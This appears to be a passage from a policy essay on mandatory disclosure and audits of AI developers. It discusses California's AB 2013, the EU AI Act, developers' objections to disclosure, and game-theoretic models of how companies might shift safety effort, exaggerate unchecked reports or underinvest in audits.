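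California's AB 2013 illustrates the first gap. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted material. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book. A developer that used it and one that did not can both truthfully say that their data contain copyrighted works, because very large collections of text usually do. In the notation used for the debtor's receipt, both types of developer hold the same item, so it does not show whether the book was used. The novelist needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit a text and learn whether the data contain it. They found no law that requires this.

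The evidence an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. To check whether medical data represent all groups of patients, an auditor would need a large random sample or the full dataset. To check whether the model treats some patients unfairly, the auditor should test the model itself. Even the full dataset would not show this, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training.

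Checking a summary is also difficult. A model may have learned from a passage without ever repeating it, so an auditor who fails to extract the passage has not shown that the developer left it out of the training data. Tests can help confirm that the developer used the data it disclosed, but finding omitted data is much harder unless the auditor already knows what to look for. As in version B, an honest developer has no simple way to prove that nothing is missing.

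Shen and colleagues use the history of food labels, the usual model for transparency in AI, to illustrate the enforcement gap. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Mathios found that mandatory labels changed what shoppers bought, but shoppers who rely on an inaccurate label may not get what they wanted.

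AB 2013 has even weaker enforcement. It names no enforcement agency and prescribes no standard form. California's attorney general could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that she owns a copyright, and she could not collect the penalties. An honest summary may also help copyright owners sue the developer. If full disclosure raised a developer's expected legal costs by $1 million, the state would have to prove at least 400 violations for the penalties to match that cost.

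The EU's standard template makes its summaries easier to compare, and EU fines are large enough to matter. But some of the evidence under the AI Act has the same weakness. Uuk describes an open letter to European leaders whose signatories point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Commission can compel a developer to hand over a safety report but cannot easily tell whether the tests in it would have revealed a dangerous model.

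### Objections to compulsion

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. In *xAI v. Bonta*, filed in December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013 partly on this ground, arguing that the law takes its property without compensation. How developers select and process data can give them a competitive advantage, and forcing them to publish it could reduce the reward for finding better methods.

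This objection applies mainly to publication, because a regulator can read a document in confidence. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules and, in some cases, reports that combine and anonymise companies' data. But the novelist and the public cannot check what only the regulator may read, and a summary that protects every secret may be too vague to prove anything. The novelist would learn more from membership access than from a summary, but Shen and colleagues warn that such access is costly and may itself expose how a developer builds its datasets.

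xAI also argued that AB 2013 compels speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), American courts are more tolerant of rules that make businesses state purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The size of a dataset fits that description fairly well. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, so a duty to publish one is easier to attack. The objection has least force against a search, because an auditor who tests a model does not make the developer say anything, just as a blood test does not make a suspect testify.

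Security is a better reason to limit access. If a regulator holds a copy of a dangerous model, thieves could steal it from the regulator as well as from the developer. When reporters asked how the Commission would protect the models it received, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by working on the developer's own systems, as METR did at Anthropic. Sharing an incident report is also much less risky than sharing a model's weights, and keeping an incident secret can be dangerous because other companies may run software with the same flaw.

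The last common objection is the burden of reporting, which depends partly on when reports are due. A company under attack should be trying to stop the attack, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report afterwards. For routine assessments, they favour reports at regular intervals, citing an argument by METR and others that this saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

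A badly designed disclosure duty can also discourage testing, as it did for the seller who had to disclose any result. If a developer must report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets how thorough they must be, it can do fewer of them or do them carelessly. Arnold and Llerena propose a minimum standard for the assessments. Article 55 similarly requires the tests themselves, although it lets the developer run them.

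## How would developers respond to compelled audits?

A developer that must run tests and admit auditors still decides where to direct its safety effort, what to report between audits and how much to write down. Compelled audits of AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured these choices. A few formal models address them instead, and most assume that developers know how the audit works and act in their own interest.

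### Effort goes where the auditor looks

Suppose a developer has one unit of safety effort to divide between two areas, say preventing its model from helping hackers and preventing it from helping people make biological weapons. Effort m reduces the harm in an area from 100 to 100(1 − m)², so each additional bit of effort reduces harm by less than the one before. An even split leaves harm of 25 in each area, for a total of 50, which is the lowest total possible.

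Suppose also that each unit of harm costs the developer 1, for example in lost customers. A new law lets an auditor measure the harm from hacking and charge a penalty of t per unit, but she has no way to measure the biological harm. If the developer spends a on hacking and 1 − a on biology, its costs are

(1 + t) × 100(1 − a)² + 100a².

It minimizes them by choosing a = (1 + t)/(2 + t), which is one half without a penalty and three-quarters with a penalty of 2. That penalty therefore reduces the harm from hacking from 25 to 6.25 but raises the biological harm from 25 to 56.25.

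The same audit works much better if the developer can hire more people. Suppose effort m in an area costs 100m² and has no upper limit. Without an audit, the developer again puts half a unit of effort into each area. The penalty now makes it put more effort into hacking without putting less into biology.

| Penalty per unit of harm | Harm from hacking (observed) | Total harm if effort is fixed | Total harm if effort can grow |
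|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 55.6 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 82 | 26 |

The harm from hacking is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from her own measurements whether the audit has reduced or increased total harm. She would have to find out whether the developer's total safety effort had grown.

Total harm rises in the fixed case because effort has diminishing returns. If every unit of effort removed the same amount of harm, the audit would shift harm without changing the total. Even with fixed effort, a one-sided audit can help if the developer would otherwise have used its staff for something else. Without an audit, a developer that bore none of the harm would make no safety effort, leaving total harm at 200. With an audit, it would put its whole unit of effort into preventing hacking, which would halve the total. Experienced safety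 researchers are scarce, so the fixed case is probably more realistic soon after a law takes effect than several years later.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a similar problem in which privacy limits what the auditor sees. She receives statistics such as how often a system wrongly flags members of each user group. Differential privacy adds random noise to these statistics to protect the people in the data. Her privacy budget is fixed, so a more precise figure for one group means a noisier one for another.

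The auditor moves first and commits to how she will divide the privacy budget and her capacity to follow up on her findings. The developer sees both choices and then decides how much to reduce each kind of harm. The developer wants to minimize the harm the audit exposes plus the cost of its effort, while the auditor wants to minimize the harm that remains, giving extra weight to harm she observes poorly.

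Burnat and Davidson consider a case much like the fixed-effort example, in which two harms start out equal, the developer uses up a fixed budget, and harm in the less visible area counts at least as much in the auditor's objective as harm in the more visible one. They prove that the developer's response then leaves the auditor strictly worse off than an even division of effort would. In other cases, the response can help or hurt the auditor. They also show by counterexample that auditing each area in proportion to its initial harm is not always best.

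In one numerical example, three groups each start with harm of 1, and the auditor gives harm to group 1 three times the weight of harm to the others. If she divides her attention equally, harm of 0.838 remains in each group. If she concentrates on group 1, its harm falls to 0.687, but the other two groups are left with 0.952 each. Compared with equal attention, this lowers the weighted total from 4.19 to 3.97 but raises the unweighted total from 2.51 to 2.59. Whether concentrating on group 1 is an improvement therefore depends on whether that group deserves the extra weight.

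Burnat and Davidson also simulated audits designed to anticipate the developer's response. When all harms had equal weight, these audits reduced the auditor's measure of poorly observed harm by 5 to 14 percent compared with giving every harm equal attention. When the weights differed, the reduction was 20 to 44 percent compared with equal attention, and 13 to 20 percent compared with attention in proportion to the weights. The simulated developers respond perfectly to the announced plan, and nobody has yet tested whether real developers do.

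### Reports that the auditor does not check

A company under continuous monitoring can also adjust its reports. Burnat and Davidson's *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that reports the same measure twelve times to an auditor, who checks only some reports and learns the true figure for each one she checks. The auditor commits to a rule first, and the company then commits to a way of reporting, knowing whatever she has disclosed. The model has no payoffs or equilibrium, so it shows how particular tricks fare against particular rules but not which tricks a company would choose.

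The auditor allows for sampling error. If a company reports a rate r from n cases, she objects only when it differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For a reported rate of 50 percent, this tolerance is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that exaggerates by 5 points therefore fails the check if it reports on 1,000 cases and passes if it reports on 100. Burnat and Davidson prove a simple lemma that, for exaggerations in this range, the company can always escape detection if the auditor follows a fixed, known schedule and uses only this test. It can exaggerate in the reports she skips or, if she skips none, report on fewer cases.

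In the simulations, an auditor who checked four of the twelve reports caught a company that exaggerated in every report at her first check. If the company knew the schedule and exaggerated only between checks, she never caught it. When she chose the dates at random and kept them secret, she caught the company in all 30 runs, whether it exaggerated every time or only in the reports it guessed she would skip. But in both cases the company exaggerated in at least eight reports. A company that exaggerated only once would escape two times out of three.

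Requiring at least 500 cases per report exposes the small-sample trick at the first check, but it also penalizes companies that really do have fewer cases. Under another rule, the auditor checks every later report once she has seen a suspicious gap. This limits how long a company can exaggerate in every report, but it doesn't stop a company that knows the regular check dates and reports honestly on them.

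Honest companies also fail the auditor's test about 5 percent of the time, so nearly one in five would fail at least once over four independent checks. A stricter threshold for failing a company keeps this share at or below 6.5 percent, but the auditor then takes about one and a half reports longer to catch a company that picks the most flattering of five estimates.

### Announcing the number of inspections

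Keeping dates secret helps the simulated auditor, but *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor can do better by announcing how intensively she will inspect. The paper's model concerns people's right to have a company delete their data. A trained AI model retains the influence of deleted data, and machine unlearning is a way to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning makes the AI model perform worse, so companies have a reason to do it carelessly.

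The company chooses how much influence ε to leave in its model from the data it is supposed to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many inspections m to carry out. In the basic game, neither sees the other's choice. Inspections can miss a violation, and in the main version of the game the auditor detects one with probability 1 − e^(−mε). If the auditor detects a violation, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly.

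Lin and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that, for a given number of inspections, each increase in the fine improves compliance by less than the one before. In their simulations, equilibrium compliance levels off in the same way. They also prove that when fines are high and many people have asked for deletion, a further increase in requests can lead the auditor to inspect less, because the company unlearns so carelessly that violations are easy to find. If the fine is 20 and an inspection costs 1, the auditor's best response to ε = 0.1 is about seven inspections, which detect half of violations, whereas at ε = 1, three inspections detect 95 percent.

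If the auditor announces the number of inspections before the company acts, her payoff is always higher than in the basic game. As in older inspection games, the benefit comes from her commitment. But her payoff includes revenue from fines minus the cost of inspections, as well as compliance. If she gives money enough weight, she announces fewer inspections than she would have carried out in secret, and the company complies less. Otherwise, she announces at least as many, and the company complies at least as well.

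In simulations by Lin and colleagues, announced audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549.30 percent and the company's by up to 74.60 percent, compared with audits by an auditor who ignores how the company will respond. They calibrated the simulations on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much a regulator of leading AI companies would gain.

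The results on secrecy and announcement are compatible, because an auditor can announce how many inspections she will carry out and keep their dates and targets secret.

### Paying auditors to find faults

These models treat the auditor as a regulator with fixed abilities. Private auditors must also decide whether to invest in good tools and staff, and *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how badly chosen payments can discourage that investment. In its model, auditors move first and choose high or low quality. AI companies see the choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The government pays the auditors but cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

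Suppose it costs an auditor 1 to be good, and that a good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60 percent of the time while a bad one never does. The government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. If companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, neither kind of auditor catches anyone, and the good one loses 1. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty does not help, since a good auditor still has nobody to catch.

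Bova recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back from any who missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor earns 0.2, while a bad one loses the payment and earns nothing. Reasoning backwards from the companies' choice shows that auditors will invest whenever the payment exceeds 1.

This conclusion is analytical, but Bova also simulates 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, no auditor stays good in the long run. With the recommended payments, many stay good in cases where society would want companies to be safe, though some still become complacent. The benefit is smaller with only ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

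The recommended scheme depends on the government finding out when an auditor has failed. If it discovers only a share r of failures, a bad auditor keeps the payment with probability 1 − r. To make an improvement that costs the auditor 1 worthwhile, the payment must exceed 1/r, which is 10 if the government discovers a tenth of failures. Bova accepts that the government needs its own capacity to monitor companies, so private auditors cannot replace a regulator's power to search. In Gujarat, back-checks provided this monitoring.

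Bova also compares private auditors with a state regulator that always detects as much as a good auditor. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down where the risks are low and society would prefer speed. Private auditors mostly stop investing in those cases. This is an advantage only if low-quality auditing coincides with low risk, which the public would find hard to check.

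### Testing less and writing less down

All four models assume the auditor has something to observe. But a developer might avoid a test whose result it would have to disclose, as in the theory of strategic ignorance, or run the test and write as little as possible about it.

There is no direct evidence so far that disclosure duties have led AI developers to do either. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company considered and rejected, and a finding that nobody wrote down leaves little trace. Researchers also have few unaffected companies for comparison, as in studies of corporate reporting rules.

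The closest evidence comes from social media. KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, compared what Meta and TikTok told European regulators about risk with internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data. This shows that the companies disclosed selectively, but not that they did less research. If anything, it shows that they kept collecting damaging data.

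The lawsuits may change that. Plaintiffs used Meta's research to argue that the company cared less about safety than it claimed. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that companies will cut back sensitive research when the findings create legal risk, and says AI developers face the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns companies' lawyers that internal debates about product design are now potential evidence. Both articles describe an incentive without measuring how AI developers have responded to it.

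A company may prefer to keep a fault out of writing if a court might later see the report. Suppose an engineer finds a fault, and a written report would make a repair more likely, which is worth 3 to the company. If there is a 20 percent chance that a court will later see the report and award an extra 20 in damages because of it, the report costs the company 4 on average, so the company would rather have the engineer mention the fault in conversation. If the chance were 10 percent, the average cost would be 2, and the report would be worth writing.

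AI developers have evidently written a lot down. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect countless court fights over AI, with a "historic paper trail" for lawyers to use. Companies produced that trail before they knew how courts would treat it, so it does not show what they will write in future.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Required tests prevent a developer from choosing not to know the results, and automatic logging prevents it from leaving them out, though logs do not record what engineers thought the results meant. But a developer can use a fixed list of tests to decide where to move its effort, as happened with the audit of hacking. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that companies may prefer to design the tests themselves so that they can shape them in their own favour. Their involvement can still be useful because they know technical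 details that outsiders do not. As a partial solution, the paper proposes that companies pay third parties to develop tests. This would guard against tests that are too easy, but the developer would still be the paying client.

An unannounced scope reduces the incentive to shift effort. Suppose the auditor in the two-area example can measure only one area per audit and picks it at random after the developer has spent its effort. With a penalty of 2, a developer with fixed effort splits it evenly, so total harm is 50 instead of 62.5. If effort can grow, total harm is 22.2 instead of 31.25. However, the auditor needs a working test for each area, and the developer has to be ready to open either one at short notice, which increases costs and security risks. A biological test that takes months to prepare may also reveal the auditor's choice in advance.

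Protecting good-faith reporting makes it less risky for developers to look for faults and record them. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that AI companies might not give the government their test results, partly for fear of leaks and reputational damage. Secure and confidential reporting could reduce those fears, but, as with reduced fines for self-reporting, the regulator would have to judge what the developer already knew. A regulator's promise of leniency also does not bind private plaintiffs. An audit privilege for these reports would solve that problem for developers, but it could also block the kind of evidence that exposed the gap at Meta.

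The same paper found no whistleblower protection for AI companies' employees or the evaluators they hired, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. Protecting these people would give the regulator informed witnesses even where there is no document to find. But a company that fears its staff will report a fault may tell fewer of them about it, leaving out some who could have helped repair it.

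Auditors have less reason to please a developer that neither chooses nor pays them. A levy on all developers could fund the auditors, and a regulator could assign them at random, much as in Gujarat. But auditing a frontier model takes expensive tools and rare skills, and Bova expects auditors to need staff with the kind of experience found at large AI companies. If only two or three organisations qualify, random assignment achieves little, because each auditor will soon be assigned to the same developers again and its staff may hope to work for them.
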